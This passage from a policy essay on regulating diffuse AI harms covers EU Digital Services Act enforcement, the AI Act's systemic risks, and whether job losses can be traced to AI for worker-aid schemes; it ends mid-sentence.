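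Measurement is also a main aim of the six bills on AI and jobs that members of Congress introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues, by contrast, that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job loss does not excuse failing to help workers today.

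Supporters can reply that studying a problem does not prevent anyone from acting on it. In June 1965, eight months before it reported, the automation commission wrote to congressional leaders to urge higher and longer unemployment benefits. Congress added a permanent programme of extended benefits in 1970. Raimondo likewise urged legislators in Washington and the states to "begin to act now", in a September 2026 statement that Senator Mark Kelly published in support of his bill. Two months later she said she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would address the threat to jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). If she is right, her commission is not delaying federal action, and its advice may be more useful to the states.

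The delay an inquiry can justify depends on the remedy. Governments can raise unemployment benefits without knowing why people lost their jobs, so they have no good reason to wait for a report. A scheme that pays only for losses caused by AI would first need an official account of which losses those are, much as the vaccine fund needed its table of injuries. That account need not take long to prepare. New York's legislature created the Wainwright Commission in the spring of 1909 and passed the commission's compensation bill in the summer of 1910.

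## The case for duties owed to society as a whole

Smuha argues in *Beyond the individual* that lawmakers should protect society from AI in a similar way to how environmental law protects it from pollution and other damage. Under environmental law, a developer must study the effects of a motorway before building it, permanent agencies measure the air, and a conservation group can challenge the project in court even if none of its members lives nearby. A commission of inquiry, by contrast, publishes its findings and disbands, often after most of the damage is done.

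Like societal harm, pollution often builds up slowly from many sources. People who live near a factory may not know or care about its smoke, and the smoke may drift to another country. Environmental law therefore does not rely only on victims who are able and willing to sue.

### Three tools from environmental law

Impact assessment is the best known of these tools. EU law has required it for large projects since 1985. The motorway's developer reports on the likely effects, the public can comment, and the authority must take the comments into account and give reasons for its decision. Smuha would similarly require public bodies to publish an assessment of the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before they design or buy an AI system for making official decisions. Anyone interested could respond, and independent auditors could check the system once it was in use.

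Smuha's model for public monitoring is the European Environment Agency, which collects data from national agencies and publishes it. The agency attributed about 239,000 deaths in the EU in 2022 to fine particles above the World Health Organization's recommended level. Hardly any of the families could have proved that dirty air killed their relative. Smuha wants a public body to report just as independently on AI's long-term effects. She accepts that the rule of law is harder to measure than air quality, but notes that existing indexes break it down into parts that researchers can score.

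The third tool is a set of rights from the Aarhus Convention of 1998. Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, comment on certain decisions, and challenge unlawful ones in court. In practice, countries open their courts mainly to environmental groups. In *Trianel* (2011), a German group challenged a coal power station. German law let such groups sue only over rules that protected individuals, but the EU's Court of Justice held that they must also be able to rely on rules that protect nature. Smuha proposes similar rights over public bodies' use of AI, including systems they buy from private companies.

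*Lujan* bars this kind of case from American federal courts, but state courts can be more open to it. Since 1970, Michigan has let any person sue to protect its natural resources.

All these tools work most easily when a public authority has a decision to make. An insurer can buy a chatbot without a permit, so there is no application for the public to comment on, as there would be for a motorway. Smuha suggests that lawmakers consider extending the rights to private services that have become part of public life, such as social media.

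### An election on TikTok

The EU has gone furthest with the largest online platforms and search engines, those that at least 10% of its population, or about 45 million people, use each month. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires them to deal with "systemic risks", including risks to public debate. Steve Peers (2026), a law professor, explains that the European Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them.

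Romania supplied an early test. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent, won the first round of the presidential election. Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026) reports that the Romanian authorities then sent the Commission classified documents describing mass disinformation campaigns on TikTok, which bots had amplified. In December Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result and the Commission opened an investigation of TikTok. A platform in TikTok's position has these duties:

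1. **Assess the risks (Article 34).** At least once a year, the company must identify the risks that arise from its service's design and use. One category is negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". TikTok would have to consider, for example, whether fake accounts could push a candidate's videos into users' feeds.
2. **Reduce them (Article 35).** Its measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". It might change its recommendation algorithm, remove fake accounts faster or label AI-generated videos.
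3. **Pay for an audit (Article 37).** An independent auditor checks the company's compliance every year.
4. **Publish the results (Article 42).** The company must release its assessment and the audit report, but may leave out confidential information.
5. **Give researchers data (Article 40).** Qualified researchers can study publicly available data, such as view counts. With a regulator's approval, they can also obtain internal data. A university team could then test whether the feed had favoured Georgescu's videos over his rivals'.

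The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover without anyone having to find a voter who changed their mind. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). At that level, its maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

These duties give the public a smaller role than Smuha's proposals would. Nobody outside the company has a right to comment on an assessment before the company acts on it, and the first public versions came out in late 2024, for assessments made in 2023. Under the Act, a board of national regulators also reports on systemic risks each year, and it published its first report in November 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. But this report compiles risks that platforms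 and outside groups have identified, whereas the European Environment Agency can draw on a network of measuring stations.

### What enforcement has produced

The table lists the main results as of early December 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* describes the cases up to June, and datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* covers the summer.

| Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading blue check marks, advertising records, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
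| Temu | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| AliExpress | Poor assessment and weak control of illegal products | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary finding, summer 2026 |
| TikTok | Feeds that repeat content about sadness or body image | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
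| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |
| TikTok | Romanian election | Commission still gathering evidence, October 2026 |

The two fines over systemic risk concern goods that people can buy and test. In Temu's case, mystery shoppers bought chargers and baby toys, and a high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Regulators have no comparable test for public debate. The Independent (Uganda) reported that the Commission's inquiry into how X handles information manipulation, which began in 2023, continued after the fine. In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* named mental health as the harm from TikTok's recommendations. The inquiry into the Romanian election was 22 months old in October, when a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that evidence from other European elections could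 also contribute to it.

So far, the fine against X has probably done the most to improve knowledge about public debate. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) explains that X's obstacles to data access had undermined research into several systemic risks. X has since agreed to give eligible researchers free access, process their applications faster and state in its terms that they may collect public data automatically.

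The Act may also do more about captured attention than American courts have. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss, and that it should switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The New Mexico judge declined to restrict these features because Meta's rivals would have kept them. That objection is weaker in the EU, where the Commission has made similar findings against TikTok and can apply the same rules to other large platforms. The Commission does not have to show that any user has a diagnosed condition, and its findings cover adults as well as children. But it relies on risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, so it still has to link lost time to those risks. Neither finding is final, and TikTok called the finding against it "entirely meritless".

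### The harms that the AI Act names

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same term, "systemic risk", for dangers from the most capable general-purpose AI models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Act's full definition, which includes foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. A lawyer could argue that mass unemployment qualifies as a systemic risk.

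The Act's preamble gives examples, including major accidents, weapons development, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. It also mentions harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content", so it partly covers the degradation of the information environment. It does not mention displacement. The nearest phrase is "economic security", which usually refers to matters such as supply chains. Researchers had considered displacement. Uuk and colleagues sorted the risks described in 86 academic works into 13 categories, one covering large impacts on the labour market and another large-scale influence on information, but they did not judge how plausible any of the risks were.

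A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers.

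A campaign of political falsehoods tailored to each voter could count as harmful manipulation, but thousands of people publishing careless machine-written pages would not, because none of them is trying to distort anyone's beliefs. Companies must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include false content and threats to economic security, but not lost jobs.

Smuha criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because it gave citizens no right to complain to the authorities and did not open companies' risk assessments to the public. The final text improves on the draft by letting anyone who suspects a breach complain to a national authority, even if they have not suffered an injury. It also requires some organisations, mainly public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. But the authority only has to take a complaint into account, and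 the public has no right to comment on the assessments.

An older EU directive gives workers more protection. The insurer that plans to replace thirty-five people would have to notify a public authority and consult the workers' representatives about ways to avoid the dismissals. It could then dismiss the workers.

### A study without an outcome

American environmental law has the same weakness. In the 1980s a company wanted to build a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. The U.S. Forest Service studied the effects, as the National Environmental Policy Act requires, and one estimate was that the local herd of mule deer might shrink by half. Opponents argued that the agency needed a complete plan for limiting the damage. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the Act prohibits only "uninformed—rather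 than unwise—agency action", so after a proper study the agency could have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost.

Under a law like this, a company could accurately predict that its writing tool would fill search results with unreliable pages, publish the prediction and release the tool. The Court has since made it harder to challenge the studies themselves. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it held that an agency approving a railway for crude oil did not have to study the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. Diffuse harm from AI is often similarly indirect, arising through what other people do with a model.

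Supporters can point out that the law can require more than assessment. European nature law generally forbids authorities from approving a project that would damage a specially protected site, unless there are overriding reasons of public interest and no alternative. Smuha also wants specific standards for AI, some of them based on outcomes. The Digital Services Act requires companies to reduce risks as well as study them, and the Commission fined AliExpress partly because its controls did not work.

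Effective measures for protecting public debate are much harder to define. The Act requires the board of regulators to identify best practices for reducing risks, but according to datalawgy, the board's second yearly report describes what platforms do without calling any practice good or best. Until regulators settle on a standard, the duty to protect public debate will require platforms to do little more than write about it.

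A study can still help opponents by putting the expected damage on record while there is time to object. Opponents of the ski resort went on fighting it on other grounds, including its need for water, and it was never built. Public AI projects could meet similar resistance, but only if authorities publish their assessments before they commit to a system.

### Fines that do not reach the injured

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski argues more broadly that laws of this type, which she calls risk regulation, seldom fully compensate injured people. The three fines in the table total €870 million, which goes to the EU's budget, not to the people who bought dangerous chargers. She adds that regulators and companies learn from lawsuits when rules have failed, so a system without lawsuits can become static. Risk regulation also works best on harms that people can count, and tends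 to start from the assumption that a company will use the technology once it has fixed the problems.

Regulators have moved faster on faulty goods than on elections, which supports Kaminski's point about counting. Her point about compensation matters less for diffuse harm, because people who have no claim do not lose one when a legislature chooses prevention. She doubts that lawsuits would reach many AI harms, partly because of *TransUnion*. The Digital Services Act also lets users seek compensation for loss caused by a breach, but they would have to prove the loss and its cause.

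Legislators could require companies to pay fines into a fund for the people affected, as the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to do. But even a good preventive duty would not replace displaced workers' income. If the preventive measures failed, or the automation was worth having, those workers would still need adjustment assistance or a share of a levy.

### Regulators and political speech

The danger of censorship is greatest where the Act comes closest to protecting public information. Someone has to decide which effects on political debate are negative, and the Commission is a political body that also proposes legislation. At the October meeting, Regnier told Romanian journalists that the Commission was not interested in who won elections, but would of course prefer a European party. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act,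 from entering the country, accusing him of pressing American platforms to censor.

Defenders reply that the Act does not make any lawful statement illegal. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, describes the Act's main articles as moving scrutiny from content to the systems that distribute it. TikTok has reported removing six covert influence networks that targeted Romanians in 2024. A company can find such networks by detecting coordinated fake accounts, without judging whether their posts are true. The Act also requires platforms to consider risks to freedom of expression, and they can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

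This reply is convincing on bots, hidden advertising and researchers' access to data. It is weaker when the Commission asks a company to recommend less of some kind of political content, because that requires judging the content. The Romanian case also rests partly on classified documents, so the public cannot yet check whether the campaigns were as large as the authorities believed. If the Commission rules against TikTok, it should publish as much of the evidence as it can.

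In the United States, the First Amendment could block even the duty to write an assessment. A 2022 California law required online companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on speech and act as censors for the state. A law that required access to data or regulated features such as autoplay would have a better chance of surviving, though companies would probably challenge that too.

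## Whether a job loss can be traced to AI, and whether help should depend on it

The proposals for helping workers differ in how much anyone would have to prove about the cause of a job loss. A version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for AI would require officials to decide which layoffs AI had caused, and Casar's tax would require a similar decision about companies that run open-weight models. Better unemployment benefits would require no decision about cause. Attribution means showing that AI caused a particular loss, and tying help to AI makes sense only if attribution can be done reliably and does workers some good.

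### Zero, 142,393 and 1.5 million

Since March 2025, New York's form for WARN notices, the advance notices of mass layoffs, has included a checkbox for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. *New York WARN Act* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none of them blamed AI or automation. In December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no such notice, but it described "the year since" the change and may have relied on the figure from the spring.

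Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, 21% of the total, according to Giella. The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694. Yet announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41%, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

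Challenger's figures count plans, some of which take years to carry out. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it may make some of those cuts by not replacing people who retire. The figures also leave out the many layoffs that no company announces. American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so the cuts attributed to AI amount to less than 1% of the total for those eleven months.

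The largest figure is a gap between actual employment and an earlier trend, rather than a count of people. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated in November that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the actual number of jobs as about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on the old trend. "They're not being hired in the first place," the researchers wrote of the missing workers. They also said that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

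The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment would have grown by a quarter of a percentage point less each year since 2019, for reasons unrelated to AI, the shortfall would be about 0.9 million instead of 1.5 million. Half a point less would reduce it to about 0.4 million. RAISE US may also have some interest in the size of the shortfall. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that Gina Raimondo runs it, that it has more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It was set up to retrain people for an economy full of AI, so it has a reason to look for a shortfall, although its partners would presumably prefer a small one.

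SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them win a promotion or other advancement. Applied to some 160 million American workers, 3% is nearly 5 million people, roughly 25 times the AI job cuts that Challenger recorded in the first eleven months of 2025 and 2026 combined.

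But only about 40 people in the survey said yes, and they may not have known why they lost their jobs. If two workers in every hundred wrongly blamed AI, the true figure would be 1%. Surveys of rare events often have this problem, because a few mistakes can make up most of the positive answers.

| Count | Result | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's notices | None from more than 160 companies | Employers' answers on a state form | Small layoffs and posts left empty |
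| Challenger's tally | 142,393 cuts, January to November 2026 | Reasons employers give when they announce planned cuts | Layoffs that nobody announces |
| Burning Glass and RAISE US | 1.5 million jobs | Gap between white-collar employment and its earlier trend | The reason for the gap |
| YouGov survey | About 3% of workers | Workers' beliefs about why they lost a job | Applicants who never learn why no job was on offer |

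Differences in coverage explain some of the disagreement, but probably not why no company in New York ticked the box. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers blamed AI for 4.7% of the cuts that Challenger counted. If 4.7% of the companies filing in New York had ticked the box, that would have been seven or eight companies. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a share of jobs and the other a share of companies, but it suggests that employers answer differently when a state asks.

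### Reasons to deny it and reasons to boast

Some of New York's employers may simply be confused. The National Law Review points out that the state added the question without amending its WARN Act, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. The form also doesn't make clear which technology counts, or whether AI must be the only reason for a layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance.

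An employer that understands the question may still prefer to leave the box empty. Ticking it could lead to newspaper stories, angry staff and awkward questions from a union. It could also cost the employer money later, if legislators tax companies that replace people with software. The employer can instead cite "economic circumstances", which is vague, usually at least partly true, and commits it to nothing.

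An executive speaking to investors has the opposite incentive. A company that says AI can now do the work appears to have a plan, whereas admitting that it hired too many people in 2021 or that its sales are falling would worry shareholders. Critics call blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons "AI washing". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (October 2026) argues that labour data do not support employers' explanations. Challenger and the data firm Lightcast recommend that an employer's plan name the work that AI will change, which would at least give outsiders something to check.

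Even a sincere announcement is a forecast, and more employers have predicted job cuts from AI than have made them. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two years of a McKinsey survey. About a year ago, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. This year, 14% said that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, notes that insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, now cite AI and tie it to long-term plans for how they work. That makes it less likely that employers cite AI because it is fashionable, but their plans could still fall short, as the survey respondents' forecasts did.

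Any scheme that acts on employers' answers will also change those answers. If attributing a layoff to AI brought staff extra benefits at no cost to the company, a sympathetic manager would do it for everyone, but hardly any manager would if it brought a tax.

### What economists can infer

Economists can look at which jobs are disappearing instead of asking for reasons. They usually begin with a measure of exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work a language model could do. Customer service and programming score high, and roofing scores low. If AI is replacing people, employment in the more exposed occupations should have fallen relative to the others after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

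*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) applied this method to individual payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping someone do it. Employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer people, and pay changed much less.

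The 16% is a decline relative to other jobs, not the share of exposed jobs lost. Suppose a company has 100 young staff in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If the first group shrinks to 90 while the second grows to 107, the relative decline is 16%, but the exposed group has lost only ten jobs. The exposed group could also have grown, as long as the other grew faster.

The study does address the most obvious rival explanation, that struggling companies happen to employ many exposed workers. The economists controlled for shocks to each firm, in effect comparing different jobs within the same company. An insurer that sheds young claims clerks but keeps its young sales staff would count towards the AI effect, while one that cuts every department equally when sales fall would not. The controls cannot remove a shock that hits one occupation in every company, such as a glut of programmers hired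 when borrowing was cheap. This is less worrying because the results hold without technology firms. But Palagashvili told the Senate hearing in July, Roll Call reported, that some of the slowdown in hiring young people may have begun before the major generative models came out, and AI cannot explain that part.

A newer study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), found no sign of a jump in unemployment. It used data for June, July and August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Fairlie and Wu reasoned that new graduates look for work in summer, and that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for the effect to show.

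One study compared the change in recent graduates' unemployment with the change among older graduates and among young people without degrees. If unemployment rose by one percentage point among recent graduates and by half a point among older ones, for example, this method would attribute the half-point difference to whatever affected recent graduates alone. The study found no statistically significant relative rise. Including people who had stopped looking but said they wanted a job added nearly two points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but the study still found no significant increase in 2026.

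The two results can both be right. Fairlie and Wu's method does not count a graduate as unemployed if she wanted to be a market analyst but is serving coffee, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues would find one analyst fewer. The age group in the payroll study also includes people without degrees. The household survey covers only about 60,000 households a month, few of which include a recent graduate, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. If AI were hurting older graduates too, subtracting the change in their unemployment would hide some of the effect.

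The researchers disagree more directly about remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations whose work people can do from home. Employers might be moving that work abroad, or might see less value in junior staff they rarely meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their result held when they left out such occupations. Their payroll data end nine months before the summer that Fairlie and Wu studied, so the explanation could have changed.

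Studies based on who uses AI are also divided. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish workers' answers about chatbots to official records and found almost no effect on their earnings or hours. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) found that American companies that advertised for people to bring generative AI into the business employed fewer junior staff than others, mainly because they hired fewer. The Danish data end in 2024 and cover people who already had jobs, so they are little evidence about jobs that employers never offered.

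The evidence points more towards slower hiring than towards layoffs, and it is strongest for young people in a few kinds of office work. It is not yet strong enough to show how many jobs AI has removed. In November, US employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, while unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). These figures are consistent with the other evidence, but one weak month could have many other explanations.

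A recession would make the causes harder to separate. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. An insurer might dismiss forty clerks in a slump, truthfully citing the economy, then buy a chatbot and rehire only five when sales recover two years later. The clerks might have kept their jobs for years without the slump, and most might have been rehired if the insurer had not bought the chatbot. A form filled in on the day of the layoff could not have recorded the chatbot's role, because the insurer had not yet bought it.

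### New laws that ask employers for the reason

Legislators have mostly responded by asking employers for more detail about whether AI caused job losses. California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires an employer to disclose when AI or another automated technology caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure. The state's employment department must publish a summary of these losses every quarter and study AI's effect on hiring. The law takes effect in July 2027. It is clearer than New York's checkbox because the duty is in a statute. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law does not change the existing size thresholds and penalties, so it normally will not cover layoffs of fewer than 50 people.

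Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, in force since October, requires employers to state in their WARN notices whether AI or other technological change is behind a reduction in staff. It also requires companies to tell job applicants when they use AI to choose between them. The act may soon show whether employers answer differently under a legal duty than they do on New York's form, though Connecticut is small and may see few large layoffs.

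New York's AI Labor Information Act would go further. Each year, publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report to the state how many people they had displaced, hours they had cut or added, jobs they had created and posts they had left empty because of AI. The state would publish totals by sector, region and size of business. The bill had passed both houses by 27 August 2026, when its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). It is the only one of the three state measures that would count posts left empty, which matters a lot if most of the losses take that form.

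The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which has not passed, would collect similar information nationally. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. The results could show whether answers from New York differ from answers elsewhere. GovAI considers the effectiveness of this and similar bills uncertain, partly because it is unclear whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

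All these laws depend on the employer's opinion. Suppose ten of an insurer's clerks leave during a year and it hires only four replacements. It has also lost some customers and reorganised a department. Under New York's bill it would have to decide how many of the six empty posts were "due to AI", and it could honestly answer six, three or none.

Making employers pay when AI causes job losses would not make the cause easier to establish. Another New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would require larger employers to give notice when AI was a substantial cause of certain job losses, and then to keep paying the affected workers for 90 days or put them through retraining. Penalties for deliberate violations could reach $10,000 a day. The payments would help the workers who received them, but employers would have a strong reason to name another cause, and officials would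 again be arguing over the cause at each workplace.

The better remedy is to collect facts from employers and leave researchers to work out the causes. An employer can state accurately that ten clerks left, that it hired four and that it began using a chatbot in March. At the Senate hearing, Palagashvili suggested that the government add each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already report, and link companies' survey answers about AI to their later hiring and pay. Researchers could then compare insurers that bought chatbots with similar insurers that didn't. The comparison would give an average effect for the group, but it would not show whether a particular clerk would have kept her job without the chatbot.

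### The case for help aimed at AI

Supporters of targeted aid argue that losing work to AI differs from other job loss. A car worker laid off in a slump may return when sales recover, or move to a rival. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues that workers can do neither if AI makes their whole industry obsolete. It adds that ordinary social insurance is poorly suited to such losses, because automation also reduces the number of people paying into it. The Goldman Sachs findings on earlier technologies give some support to the claim that these losses are different, since people who lost jobs to technology did worse than other displaced workers.

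Targeting also keeps costs down and may be easier to sell politically, since a levy on AI companies is easier to defend if the money goes to people AI has hurt. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a stronger unemployment system for everyone, but would reserve wage insurance for workers over a certain age who take a lower-paid job "due to AI disruption". Its example is a 56-year-old displaced by automation.

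The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced on 23 October 2026, also combines the two approaches. Most of it applies whatever the cause of a job loss. But it includes a Transition Wages programme for people who have lost jobs to technological change, with up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. To run that programme, someone would have to decide which workers had lost their jobs to technology.

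### The case for help whatever the cause

Nixon faced the same choice in 1973. His plan would have required states to pay unemployed workers at least half their old wage, up to a ceiling, whether they had lost their jobs to imports, a bankruptcy or anything else. Congress instead kept the separate programme for workers who lost jobs to trade, and loosened its eligibility test. States still set their own benefits, which vary widely in amount and duration.

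Most of Wyden's bill revives this approach. It would set federal minimum standards for benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits now last up to 26 weeks, but could last 52 when the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. A new jobseeker's allowance would help people outside the system, such as gig workers.

The bill's trigger suits a deep recession better than a slow loss of office jobs. If all 1.5 million missing white-collar workers were unemployed, they would raise the national unemployment rate by less than one percentage point, from 4% to about 5%. The higher minimum benefit would help them even without a crisis.

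The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* proposes reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason", and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours ordinary unemployment insurance over new schemes. The latter cites an estimate by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo that industrial robots reduced American employment between 1990 and 2007. There was no mass unemployment in those years, because on average people found other work. AI may affect far more occupations at once than robots did, which would weaken the comparison, but it would also make it harder to tell which job losses AI had caused.

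Robert Litan, an economist, has long argued for wage insurance. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, a Brookings paper he co-wrote about twenty years ago, proposed covering all permanently displaced full-time workers who took a job at lower pay. They would have been paid half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 a year, for two years. Someone whose pay dropped from $50,000 to $37,500 would have received $12,500 in total, compared with a total limit of $10,000 under TAA.

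The earlier proposal would have cost roughly $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* now offers a plan, with cost estimates, to protect workers from disruption by AI. The earlier proposal shows that officials could run such a plan without deciding whether AI caused a layoff, because they would check the worker's old and new wages and confirm the layoff.

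The old price also gives a rough estimate of what targeting would save. If AI accounted for 21% of displacement, the same share as in Challenger's count of announced job cuts, a scheme limited to those workers would cost about $5 per worker a year instead of $25. The $20 saved would have to pay for investigators and outweigh the harm from delays and from wrongly turning workers away.

### How often a causal test would be wrong

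When a cause is rare, many of the claims a test approves will be wrong even if its error rates look respectable. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, and AI caused 100 of the losses. An official approves 80% of the people AI displaced and 10% of the others. That makes 80 correct approvals and 90 wrong ones, so more than half of the money goes to people it was not meant for, while 20 people AI displaced get nothing. If AI had caused 210 of the losses, there would be 168 correct approvals and 79 wrong ones, so nearly a third of approvals would still be wrong.

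The error rates are invented, but TAA's history gives no reason to expect much better ones. Its officials approved almost nobody at first, and later investigators treated similar petitions differently. Such a scheme would be hard to defend to the people it refused, who would be no better off than the 90 it approved by mistake.

*Toward Livelihood Insurance* describes a way to target help without deciding each worker's case. The economist Robert Shiller proposed insurance that pays according to how everyone in an occupation is faring. If translators' average income fell by 30%, every insured translator would receive a payment, and nobody would have to prove why the income had fallen. A translator who had kept all her clients would be paid despite losing no work, and one who lost everything in a good year for translators would get nothing. Governments would also have to create the market or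 run the insurance themselves, since private insurers have not done so. But the proposal fits the evidence economists can produce, which is about occupations rather than individuals.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Governments could cheaply check the reliability of any test for whether AI caused a layoff. They could have two groups of trained officials separately review the same files on a few hundred layoffs, then see how often the groups agreed. New York could also compare its layoff notices with what the same companies told investors. If companies that left the automation box empty had attributed the layoffs to AI on earnings calls, employers' answers could not be relied on to decide who gets help.

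Researchers could also find out whether workers who lose their jobs to AI do worse than others who lose similar jobs at the same time. A large difference would strengthen the case for extra help, but not necessarily for testing whether AI caused the job loss, because wage insurance automatically pays more to people whose wages fall further. The test would be worthwhile only if the cause predicted a need that the size of the loss did not, such as training for a completely different occupation.

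The right kind of help also depends on how long people are out of work. Marinescu (2025) argues in *Resilient by Design* that if AI causes only brief spells of unemployment, governments should insure people's incomes and help them move to new work. If it leaves large numbers permanently out of work, an income guarantee would make more sense, and there would be less reason to worry that generous support discourages people from working. Neither policy requires proof that AI caused a particular job loss. Governments would need to track how long people stay out of work and whether their old occupations recover.

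The strongest reason to avoid a causal test may be that it would miss young people who were never hired, since they have no layoff for an official to investigate. Most of them don't qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance either, because benefits depend on past wages, a limit that Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* emphasises. An allowance for jobseekers with little or no work history could reach them. If slower hiring continues to account for most of the losses, this allowance would probably do more good than any scheme for tracing layoffs to AI.

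## Whether losses of information and attention can be measured

People may dispute whether AI caused a layoff, but they agree that someone lost a job. It is harder to agree that someone lost an hour to an app, since they may have enjoyed it, or that the public became worse informed, since nobody continuously measures what the public knows. Without some measure of these losses, a court cannot set damages and a legislature has no basis for setting the rate of a levy. Researchers have made more progress in measuring losses of attention than losses of information.

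### What students would pay to leave together

Economists usually value a free app by asking how much money people would want to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, added two further questions. In 2023 they asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram in three situations:

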